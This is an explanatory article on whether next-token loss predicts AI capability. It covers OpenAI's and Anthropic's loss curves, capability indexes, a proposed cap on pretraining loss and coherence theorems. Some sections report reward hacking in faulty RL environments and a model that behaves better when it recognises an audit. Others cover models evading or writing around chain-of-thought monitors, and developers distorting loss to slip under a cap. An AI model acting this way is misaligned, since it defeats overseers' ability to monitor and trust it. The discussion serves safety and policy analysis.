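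A straight line fitted to weak models may thus underestimate how much the next drop in loss will improve scores, though the new curve can't continue forever either, because no score can exceed 100%. The link between loss and scores was also visible only after extra training. Loss seems to measure how much a base model could do with suitable preparation, which is often more than it does when tested without it.

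### The acceleration in 2026

METR analysed OpenAI's figures two days after their release. Leaving out the internal model, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Under the power laws that Kaplan and Hoffmann found, each doubling of a model's size or data lowers the loss by slightly less than the previous doubling, so steady growth in resources would not by itself produce such a break.

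The size of the acceleration is uncertain because a fit of this kind estimates four numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break) from only about a dozen models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend.

The loss also fell unevenly before the break. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than the fitted line falls in the whole period before the break, and then barely changed. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had a similar loss, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss than the models released around it, and GPT-5.5 only matched it more than a year later. Between GPT-4 and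 GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year. The rate since February is about four times that average and seven times the slope of METR's first line.

Don't Worry About the Vase reads the figures as further evidence that progress in AI research is accelerating and will probably continue to accelerate. Pachocki is optimistic about pretraining and, according to overfeed.news, thinks a rapid succession of fundamental advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

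gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a more ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved its problems. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2, and the largest training runs usually take three or four. OpenAI would have had time to apply its accumulated ideas and then train one or more larger models on computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

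This explanation accounts for both the flat years and the sudden drop. If gw is right, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of delayed improvements. If research has instead become permanently faster, the loss should keep falling quickly through 2027.

According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, possibly in part because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This supports gw's account of why OpenAI's break is so sharp. But the backlog may not fully explain the break, because Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up without the same long plateau. The two companies used different text, so their slopes are not directly comparable.

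Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute. Such a chart would show whether OpenAI mainly trained larger models or got a lower loss from the same compute. It would not show whether people or AI systems found the better methods, or when they found them.

### Possible measurement artefacts

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase presents this concern as doubtful but still possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data.

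The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is one possible explanation. If OpenAI didn't correct for it, and the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a later model that predicted as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. Progress after GPT-4 would then look smaller than it was, which could make a steady decline in loss look like a plateau. The 2024 change could not by itself cause the drop in 2026, but it could exaggerate the contrast with earlier years.

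The mix of training data could matter more. Raschka mentions the share of code in that mix as one of the unglamorous choices behind pretraining gains. A developer that trains on more code should get a lower loss on code, even if the model becomes no better at predicting other text. Programming has become one of the main uses of these models since 2022, so developers have had good reason to add code. A second loss curve, for example on recent news articles, would help show how much of the gain is specific to code.

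Held-out code is also hard to keep separate from training data, because programmers copy code. Xuyang and colleagues removed duplicates and near-duplicates from the public code they used for testing, and tried to exclude code written by models, since it could favour models of the same family. Both precautions are relevant to a company whose own models now write much of its code. If later models trained on near-copies of the test files, or if the test files contain code in those models' own style, the loss would fall for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Outsiders can't check for either problem because the test code is private.

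A small sample adds less noise to the differences between models than to the losses themselves, because all the models predict the same text and an unusually hard file raises every model's loss. Huang and colleagues found that the correlation with benchmark scores stopped improving beyond about three million characters. A greater risk than noise is that a small set covers only a few kinds of program, on which the models may have improved unusually quickly.

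### Do loss values foretell new abilities?

Pachocki links particular losses to new abilities. According to Abu-Fadel, he writes that GPT-4's loss level coincided with productive chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Below a loss of 0.8, OpenAI saw "transformative capabilities" emerge in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics. If these links were reliable, a developer could use a new base model's loss as an early warning of new abilities.

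But Pachocki matched these abilities to loss values after the abilities had appeared. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, objected that nobody had "predicted which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". Many other things changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, including the amount of reinforcement learning and the time models could spend reasoning. A chart that used release date instead of loss would also show mathematical breakthroughs near the end.

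Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's later models did not consistently have lower losses, and ability did not track loss. GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4 but was much more capable, so a loss of about 0.91 was not enough to produce the abilities of late 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025 to post-training and reasoning.

It might still have been necessary. Perhaps reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason well only if the base model is already good enough, and GPT-4 was the first of OpenAI's models to reach that level. Researchers could test this by giving the same post-training to base models with different losses. If reasoning improved suddenly near the same loss in several families of models, that would be good evidence for a threshold. A gradual improvement would suggest that 0.91 is just the loss OpenAI's model happened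 to have when the company tried the method.

Pachocki has made one prediction in advance. According to overfeed.news, he expects further transformative capabilities as models enter the 0.68 to 0.70 loss range. If METR's recent slope continued from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.76, OpenAI's public models would reach 0.70 in about five months, compared with nearly three years at the earlier slope.

The prediction is too vague to be a good test, since a striking result in almost any field might count as a transformative capability. A stricter version would list tasks that GPT-6.2 Astra fails and give the probability that a model with a loss of 0.69 will pass each one. Those probabilities could then be graded with a Brier score.

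### What Pachocki concedes

Pachocki acknowledges that the amount of held-out data is small and that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower the measured perplexity. The measurement scores the model's immediate prediction of each token in an existing text. A model may reason about a difficult bug for several thousand tokens and then write the correct fix, but none of that work affects its loss on the original file. The score therefore reflects little of the reasoning that, by his account, became productive at GPT-4's level.

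Pachocki writes that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he considers this less important than establishing shared safety measures. He proposes that developers agree on limits on loss and not pass them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. But a developer could stay within such a limit and still make its models more capable through post-training. Techkoll quotes Kaplan as saying that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly increased measured capabilities with almost no change in loss.

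## Models with equal loss and unequal ability

When Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December 2026, it also gave each model's score on a capability index, a single scale that combines many benchmark results. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because a developer can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, one of which is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while its loss stays almost the same.

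### How a capability index works

Averaging each model's benchmark scores would not give a fair ranking. Developers test different models on different benchmarks, and 60% on a hard one may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, deals with this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. In its basic form, it assumes that a model with ability C will get this score on a benchmark with difficulty D:

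score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values of *a*, *C* and *D* that best fit the known scores.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a = 0.1. A model with an ability of 127 should score 21%, and one with an ability of 149 should score 71%. Only the differences between abilities and difficulties matter, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

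Anthropic uses its own version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores cannot be compared directly with Epoch's.

### Kaplan's comparison

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives these figures from Kaplan's charts:

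| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The Claude losses are not comparable with the OpenAI losses, because each company measured loss on its own text and in its own units. The index scores also favour Claude somewhat, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the configuration available to the public. Neither problem affects comparisons between models from the same company.

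From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model with an extended reasoning mode, gained more over Claude 3.6 than Claude 3.6 had over Claude 3.5. The near-identical losses suggest that each group of models was built on the same base model or very similar ones.

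GPT-4.5 is the most awkward case for a limit on loss. It had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index, so a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Better prediction did help GPT-4.5, which beat GPT-4o by 10 points without being a reasoning model. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan treats loss as a rough lower bound on what a model can do. A low loss is good evidence that a model can do a lot, but a higher loss doesn't show that it can't. Even the lower bound is only a tendency, because a large table of word sequences can also lower the loss, as in the 6.7-second speedrun record.

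Over long periods, loss can look like a better guide to ability than it is. A straight line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 rises 10 index points for every 0.028 that the loss falls. The line predicts a score of 178 at GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761, and the actual score is 176.4. The match is partly luck, because the line doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which had already added about 20 points by the time of o3. Better pretraining and heavier reinforcement learning both raised the score between 2024 and 2026, but a comparison based on loss alone attributes both gains to the fall in loss.

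Smaller reversals also appear among Anthropic's latest models. An internal model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and an index score of 175.8. Opus 5.5, released in September, had a higher loss of 0.243 but scored 177.4.

### How fast ability rises at a fixed loss

Ivanov measured the same effect in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This made it possible to compute every base model's loss on the same recent text and correct for differences between tokenizers. The study covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion weights. Ivanov fitted their ECI scores with a linear formula:

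ECI = constant − b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c is the yearly rise in score among models with the same loss. Its estimated value is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over roughly the same period, so ability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the overall trend (interval 35% to 75%).

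The formula fits well, explaining 90% of the variation in scores. Separating the contributions of loss and release date is harder, because newer models also tend to have lower losses and the sample has only 19 models. The result changed little under simple variations of the method. It changed more when Ivanov looked only at models from one laboratory, though the error bars still included 52%.

Release date is also a proxy for everything that improved besides prediction. Developers may have used better reinforcement learning, trained on a stronger model's answers or let their models reason for longer. The study can't separate the effects of these changes.

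Ivanov argues that if the result carries over to the leading closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. He is unsure that it would carry over, especially once a cap had changed what developers work on. A company that could no longer improve its base models would probably move staff and computing power into post-training, reducing the slowdown. But post-training might also bring smaller and smaller gains if the base model never improves, which could slow progress by more than half. Data from the 19 models can't show which effect would be larger, because their developers were free to improve both base models and post-training.

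### Why loss and ability sped up at different times

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the top ECI score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in that period. In early 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times as fast, but the ECI's trend showed no matching change.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, breaks the ECI trend down by company. The 2024 acceleration turns out to belong to OpenAI, whose models then set the overall record for a while. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled too, but only in late 2025. Some people attribute that later speed-up to AI agents helping with research. nostalgebraist suspects that it was the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later. On this account, each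 company's abilities sped up when it learned to train reasoning models, whatever its loss was doing at the time.

On 5 December, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation for why the rapid fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 did not make the ECI rise faster. As Techkoll describes their note, models differ in how well they predict and also in how effectively they use additional output tokens. A model can spend those tokens on trying several approaches, checking a result or correcting a mistake. The ECI and METR's own capability index both let models use output tokens flexibly, so scores on both depend partly on this second skill. Next-token loss doesn't, because it measures only the immediate prediction.

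A made-up example shows how this could hide a break. Suppose that before 2026, OpenAI's models gained 14 index points a year from better use of tokens and 2 from better prediction. From 2026 on, they gained 6 from better use of tokens and 10 from better prediction. The index would rise by 16 points a year in both periods, but the loss would start falling much faster in 2026.

METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports. One could test it by giving every model the same benchmarks without letting the models reason before they answer. If the hypothesis is right, those scores should show a break in early 2026.

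### People predict text worse than small models do

People are an even stronger example of poor prediction with high ability. In the guessing game that Shlegeris and colleagues ran, every player was less accurate than GPT-Neo-125M, a 2021 model about the size of the smallest GPT-2. That model could not reliably answer questions or write a working program of any length.

Counting correct first guesses might be unfair to people, so the team ran a second game to estimate human perplexity. Because nobody can quickly give a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, the game showed 54 participants a passage and two candidate tokens, the real one and one generated by a small GPT-2 model. Participants chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, to say how likely a given candidate was to be the real one. The game scored them with a weighted version of the log score, designed so that honest answers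 would score best.

These comparisons are enough to estimate a full probability. If h(x) is the probability a person would give to token x, the probability of the real token y is

h(y) = 1 / Σ h(x)/h(y)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A few likely tokens make up most of the sum, so a sample of comparisons gives an approximate answer. By this estimate, people were also worse than GPT-2-large, a model from 2019.

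The estimate is rough because it uses only 120 positions in the text and assumes that all participants would give the same probabilities. The gap in first guesses shrank considerably when the team looked only at whole words, so that comparison depends on what counts as a token. People are not used to guessing fragments of words, and models may estimate more accurately how common rare names are.

Predicting web text well and doing useful work are very different skills. A model can improve its score slightly at hundreds of points in a passage by knowing, for example, how often a comma follows a certain phrase. It can be slightly better than a person at nearly all of these predictions and much worse at the few that require thought.

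### Coverage and repeated attempts

Researchers knew before the first reasoning models that loss doesn't determine ability. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Hong Liu and colleagues at Stanford trained models on artificial languages simple enough for the loss to reach its theoretical minimum. Training for longer, using a larger network, and changing the training algorithm could each change how well a model did on other tasks while its loss stayed at that minimum.

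The better models were in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. The team proved that ordinary training tends to move models towards such regions. This difference arises during pretraining, so it can't explain why two models built on the same base model differ, but it does mean that loss doesn't fully describe even the base model.

The link between loss and benchmark results is often irregular in practice too. A 2025 meta-analysis of scaling results found that task performance improved predictably with pretraining loss in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the relationship between the two.

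In *The Coverage Principle* (2025), Fan Chen and colleagues argue that the success of post-training depends on whether the base model gives good answers enough probability to produce them occasionally. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen an answer that the model has produced at least once.

Suppose two base models face a large set of problems, each with one correct answer. Model A gives every correct answer a probability of 1%. Model B gives half of them 50% and the other half 0.1%. Their average losses on the correct answers are

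A: −ln 0.01 = 4.61

B: (−ln 0.5 − ln 0.001) / 2 = 3.80

Model B has the lower loss and solves 25% of the problems on the first try, while A solves 1%. But suppose each model may try every problem many times, and a checker recognises a correct answer. A model that succeeds with probability p on each try solves a problem within k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Tries per problem | Model A solves | Model B solves |
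|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | 63% | 55% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 82% |

Model A overtakes B at 77 tries. By then B has solved all its easy problems and is making slow progress on the rest. In reinforcement learning, A would earn some reward on nearly every problem, but B would earn it much less often on its hard half. After such training, A might well be the stronger model, even though it started with the higher loss.

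Chen and colleagues measure coverage by comparing the model with the source of the good answers. For a given N, which corresponds roughly to the number of tries allowed, they compute the share of good answers that are at least N times as likely to come from the source as from the model. A smaller share is better. If the source always gives the correct answer, the ratio of the two probabilities is 100 on every problem for A, and either 2 or 1,000 for B. At N = 50, the share is 100% for A and 50% for B. At N = 200, it is 0% for A and still 50% for B. Loss averages over all these cases, so it can't show which model is better for a given number of tries.

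A low loss does guarantee some coverage. If K is the avoidable part of the loss on whole answers, then

share missed ≤ K / (ln N − 1 + 1/N)

For model B at N = 200, this gives 3.80 / 4.30, or 88%, although the true share is 50%. For model A, the bound is uninformative because it is above 100%, although the true share is zero. The bound gets worse for long answers because the avoidable loss adds up over tokens. An answer of 1,000 tokens with an avoidable loss of 0.05 per token has K = 50, which makes the bound useless for any realistic number of tries.

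Chen and colleagues also prove that training on next-token loss improves coverage. With more data, coverage improves faster than the loss itself, and without the same penalty for length. This helps explain why pretraining prepares models so well for reinforcement learning, even though the loss is an unreliable measure of how well it has prepared them.

The figures for o1 and o3 are consistent with this. A base model like GPT-4o's may already have produced good chains of reasoning, but rarely. Reinforcement learning could make them common and so raise the model's benchmark scores without changing the base model's loss.

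### The proposal to cap loss

Each of Pachocki's limits would hold until developers reach a concrete milestone, and further limits would then follow. His example, quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki bases the limits on "perplexity and other measurements", so objections to a cap on loss alone don't fully apply to his proposal.

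Loss has an advantage over the measure that lawmakers use now. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define frontier models by a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. 机器之心 reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that were the most capable available at the time. Kaplan explains that training methods have improved so quickly that loss now reflects ability much better than total training computation does. He thinks a developer might stay at the forefront without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run.

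### Making the loss look worse

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people target it. The usual danger is that people inflate a score, for example by training a model on the test questions. Under a cap, a developer would want its loss to look bad. This is much easier, because almost any damage to the predictions raises the loss, while lowering it on new text takes real progress.

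*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives some real tokens a probability of zero. Minus the logarithm of zero is infinite, so the model's average loss is infinite, even if it can do nearly everything else.

An auditor would notice that, but a developer could use a less obvious method, such as dividing all the model's raw numbers z by 3 before converting them to probabilities. Where the model would have given two tokens 90% and 10%, it now gives them 68% and 32%. If 90% and 10% were the true probabilities, the expected loss rises from 0.33 to 0.47. The model still ranks the tokens in the same order, and multiplying by 3 restores the original probabilities. An auditor could also catch this by testing whether rescaling z lowers the loss.

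Other choices are harder to police because a developer might make them for good reasons. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several that could raise the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning:

- changing how the learning rate shrinks at the end of pretraining
- adding other training objectives, or replacing next-token prediction with a method such as text diffusion
- letting the format of the test data drift away from the format the model trained on

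None of these costs the developer much, because customers pay for ability, not for a low pretraining loss. To get a low score on a capability index, a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and auditors have a better chance of detecting a lie.

Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training programs and data, then give the model extra training to bring out hidden abilities. But they think it may be unclear what counts as gaming. For example, a company might switch to predicting several tokens at once because that works better, and its new loss figures would not be comparable with the old ones.

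Different tokenizers make losses per token hard to compare, even when everyone acts in good faith. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token, so a naive common limit would bind Anthropic first. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard. That seems right for the unit of measurement, since measuring loss per byte removes most of the difference. Larsen and colleagues also expect that a third party could easily assemble a shared test set.

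People who favour slowing AI development disagree about how serious the problem is. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to a post by Davidmanheim, argued that it must be easy to raise a model's loss while barely hurting the abilities its developer cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial, but thought most other plausible measures would be easier to game. Kaplan's comparison with the capability index is a good reason to doubt that other measures would be easier to game. The answer may depend on whether developers are trying to cheat or making choices that happen to suit them.

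### Would a cap make models less safe?

Kaplan's third objection is that developers could work around a cap on pretraining. They could take smaller, cheaper base models and train them with much more reinforcement learning. They could even move ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, where the cap would not apply.

Kaplan thinks the resulting models could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each with its own tasks and rewards. If a reward is badly designed, a model can learn to raise its score instead of doing the intended task, and more training strengthens this behaviour. Faulty environments contributed to some of the misbehaviour that Anthropic recently reported. Kaplan also says that, over several generations of Claude, better base models have tended to learn more general lessons from alignment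 training, the part of post-training that teaches good behaviour.

As evidence, he gives misalignment scores from an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together. Lower scores are better.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The scores improve at each step, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test. A model that recognises an audit may behave better during it than elsewhere, so this awareness could partly explain Fable 5.2's low score.

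Even without that problem, the comparison would be only indirect evidence about a cap. All four models went through the same round of post-training, but Kaplan worries about a small model that receives far more reinforcement learning than a large one. A better experiment would train a small and a large base model to the same capability score and then audit both. With only four models, it's also hard to tell whether size, loss or some other difference improved the scores.

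Other evidence, however, supports Pachocki's choice of a limit on pretraining, since his concern is that monitoring will stop working. A stronger base model can do more without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI found that its models can complete more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss falls. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought when asked to.

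Kaplan accepts these findings but replies that the models doing the monitoring will also improve. He considers it riskier to limit pretraining but leave reinforcement learning unrestricted. Nobody has measured the two risks on a common scale, and his judgement is not an argument against limiting both.

### Unused progress and the case for a cap

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assess a simple version of the proposal, in which developers stop lowering their loss for at least a few months. They think it would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI development.

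Their main concern is overhang, which is progress that a company has made but not yet used. A cap on finished models doesn't stop researchers from finding better training methods. If the cap later ends, or one company breaks it, that company could apply all the accumulated methods at once and return to something close to the original trend. A rival that stole the methods could do the same. OpenAI's loss may have dropped in a similar way in 2026, if gw is right that the company had a backlog of delayed improvements.

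Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. That AI could then find ways to build smarter systems despite the cap. Kaplan's comparison makes this more plausible, because o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with nearly the same loss. But that gain came when large-scale reinforcement learning was new, and another 22 points may be harder to get without a better base model.

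Larsen and colleagues still support the cap. An overhang makes things worse only if the harm from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and that burst might not happen, because the cap might last or end gradually. Blatant gaming would probably be noticed, and developers could then improve the standard. The cap is incomplete because it omits post-training, but a first agreement could make further limits easier to add. They would like those to include a limit on research into better pretraining methods, which would address the overhang directly.

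Ivanov similarly argues that a cap could still be worth having if it only halved the rate of progress, and that this might even be the right amount of slowing.

### Loss as an early warning

A developer can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, but needs a nearly finished model to compute a capability index. If the loss is unexpectedly low, the developer can tighten security and prepare harder tests before training the model to act as an agent.

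Used this way, a low loss would prompt extra tests. GPT-4.5's loss would rightly have done so, even though the model turned out to be less capable than o3. But o3's loss would not have prompted them, so a developer could not skip the tests just because a model's loss was high. Gaming would also matter less, because a company that uses loss for its own planning gains nothing by distorting it. Gaming would become a problem again if a low loss triggered burdensome duties that outsiders enforce.

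Don't Worry About the Vase argues that changes in loss between models of the same family matter most at first. A sudden drop can serve as an early warning even if nobody knows how the new figure compares with another company's.

### What Kaplan would measure as well

Kaplan would keep loss as a warning and add three measurements, which Faisal lists. The first is a capability index for the model after post-training, which would show the gains that separated o3 from GPT-4o. The result depends on the test settings, since a model may score much lower with a tight limit on output tokens. A fair test would need to specify the tools and number of tokens each model may use, or let an evaluator look for the settings that bring out its full ability.

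The second is a test of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it. This addresses Pachocki's concern about monitoring more directly than loss does. Two models with the same index score could differ greatly in how easily a monitor catches them.

The third is how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. No test of a single finished model can measure this, because it depends on how many agents a company runs, which decisions it leaves to them and how closely staff check the results.

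Outsiders can't verify any of these figures for a model they can't access. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on its index, almost seven points above Fable 5.2, its best public model. Kaplan therefore wants independent evaluators to work inside the laboratories with access similar to employees', and 机器之心 reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. Kaplan also supports a fixed waiting period after training, during which a company would not use a new frontier model for AI research. Evaluators could use that time to test whether the model evades monitoring before it helps build its successor.

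## A theorem and a path puzzle on coherent text

Next-token loss measures the coherence of a model's writing only indirectly. Whether a low loss guarantees coherent text depends on how good the predictions are.

Perfect predictions would be enough, because of the chain rule of probability. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it:

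P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The phrase " the ferry was late" got its joint probability of 0.01 in this way. A program writes a text by drawing a token according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. If every probability is exactly right, the program produces each possible document as often as it occurs in real writing. Suppose a character who died in chapter two speaks again, perhaps as a ghost, in one out of 200 real novels. The same would happen in one out of 200 novels written with a perfect predictor, although nobody trained it on whole plots.

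This holds for any kind of text, so writing one token at a time doesn't in itself rule out planned plots or long proofs. But no real model has perfect probabilities, and whether its text stays coherent depends on how much damage small errors can do and whether training makes them small enough.

### Cao and Vempala's theorem

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) studies this using distinguishers, which are tests for telling a model's writing from real text. A distinguisher takes the text so far and the next k tokens, and outputs 1 if something is wrong and 0 otherwise. For example, it might check whether a sum is correct or whether a dead character speaks.

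A distinguisher's advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations than for the real ones, averaged over all positions in real documents. If it flags 6% of the model's continuations and 1% of the real ones, its advantage is 0.05.

The theorem is about recurrent networks, which read a text token by token and keep what they need in a working memory. Choose a window of k tokens, a maximum size d for the tests (which are also recurrent networks) and a tolerance ε. Minimising next-token loss then gives, with probability at least 0.9, a model against which no such test has an advantage above ε. Nobody needs to write the tests or know what they check. Up to a constant factor, the model needs a size of

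k²(d + k) / ε⁴

which doesn't depend on the length of the documents.

The proof turns every successful test into a way of lowering the loss. Suppose a test flags 10% of a model's continuations and 2% of the real ones, so its advantage α is 0.08. Multiply the probability of each flagged continuation by e^(−α), then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The model now produces flagged continuations 9.3% of the time, which is slightly closer to real text. Cao and Vempala prove that, with such changes made throughout a document, the loss per token falls by at least

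α² / 4k

Suppose a developer finds the best possible network of one size, then the best of a slightly larger size, and the loss barely improves. Then no test of the chosen kind can have a large advantage over the smaller network, because the developer could have built such a test into the larger network and lowered the loss by more.

The loss starts at ln V or less and cannot fall below zero, so it can't keep dropping by a large enough amount at every size. With ε = 0.1, k = 50 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a large enough drop is 0.00005 per token, less than a four-thousandth of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenAI's code. At most about 230,000 steps in size can lower the loss that much. Cao and Vempala choose the starting size at random from a list ten times as long, which gives the probability of 0.9.

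The theorem assumes that the network has the lowest loss that any network of its size and running time could reach, measured on the whole distribution of text rather than a finite sample. Developers can't ensure this, because they have only finite samples and ordinary training may get stuck at a higher loss. The theorem also assumes a recurrent working memory, but most current language models are transformers, which use attention instead.

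The running time is the least realistic part. If the slowest test takes τ steps, the bound on the model's running time is

τ × (k × 2ᵏ)^O(k/ε²)

The modified model must go through every possible k-token continuation to rescale the probabilities, and each further improvement multiplies the computation. If the unspecified constant in the exponent is 1, the bound for k = 10 and ε = 0.1 is about 10⁴⁰¹⁰ times τ.

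Some texts probably do require enormous amounts of computation. Cao and Vempala give the example "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A test can check a proposed answer by multiplying, but for large enough numbers nobody knows a fast way to find the factors on an ordinary computer. A program that plans the whole sentence can avoid factoring by picking the primes first, multiplying them, and writing the product at the beginning. A next-token predictor that receives only the product must factor it to complete the sentence correctly.

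### What a small gap in loss allows

Cao and Vempala also prove a simpler inequality that applies to any model, however it was trained. Call the difference between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss on the same text the gap. Over a window of k tokens, no test can have an advantage above

√(k × gap / 2)

Over a window of k tokens, the gaps at each token add up to about k × gap. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits how much the probability of a "yes" on a yes-or-no test can differ between two distributions with that total gap.

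With a gap of 0.01 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when one uses the natural logarithm), the limit is √(0.005k):

| Window k | Largest possible advantage |
|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 0.1 |
| 50 tokens | 0.5 |
| 200 tokens | 1 (no guarantee) |

A difference of 0.01 in average loss, such as between 3.30 and 3.29, could spoil nearly every long paragraph. Suppose that once in every 200 tokens, only one continuation fits the earlier text. A model gives that continuation a probability of 0.135 and predicts everything else perfectly. Its average loss is only −ln(0.135) / 200 = 0.01 above the minimum, but when it generates text, it contradicts what came earlier at 86% of these points.

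Harmless errors, such as favoring "large" over "big" slightly too often, could produce the same gap in average loss.

Real gaps have been larger than 0.01. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted puts Chinchilla's loss at 1.94, which is 0.25 above the minimum of 1.69. With that gap, the inequality guarantees nothing for windows of eight tokens or more. Models of that generation could still write sensible paragraphs, presumably because many of their errors were harmless. The inequality can't explain that success because it describes only the worst case.

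### The star-graph puzzle

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a simple task on which ordinary training gets stuck far from the minimum. The model receives a shuffled list of arrows between numbered points, a start and a goal. The arrows form a star, with several arms leading out from the start and the goal at the end of one arm. For example:

12→5, 9→1, 7→3, 1→8, 3→12, 7→9; start 7, goal 8

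The model has to write the path 7, 9, 1, 8. The easy method is to work backwards from 8, because only 1 leads to 8, only 9 leads to 1, and only 7 leads to 9.

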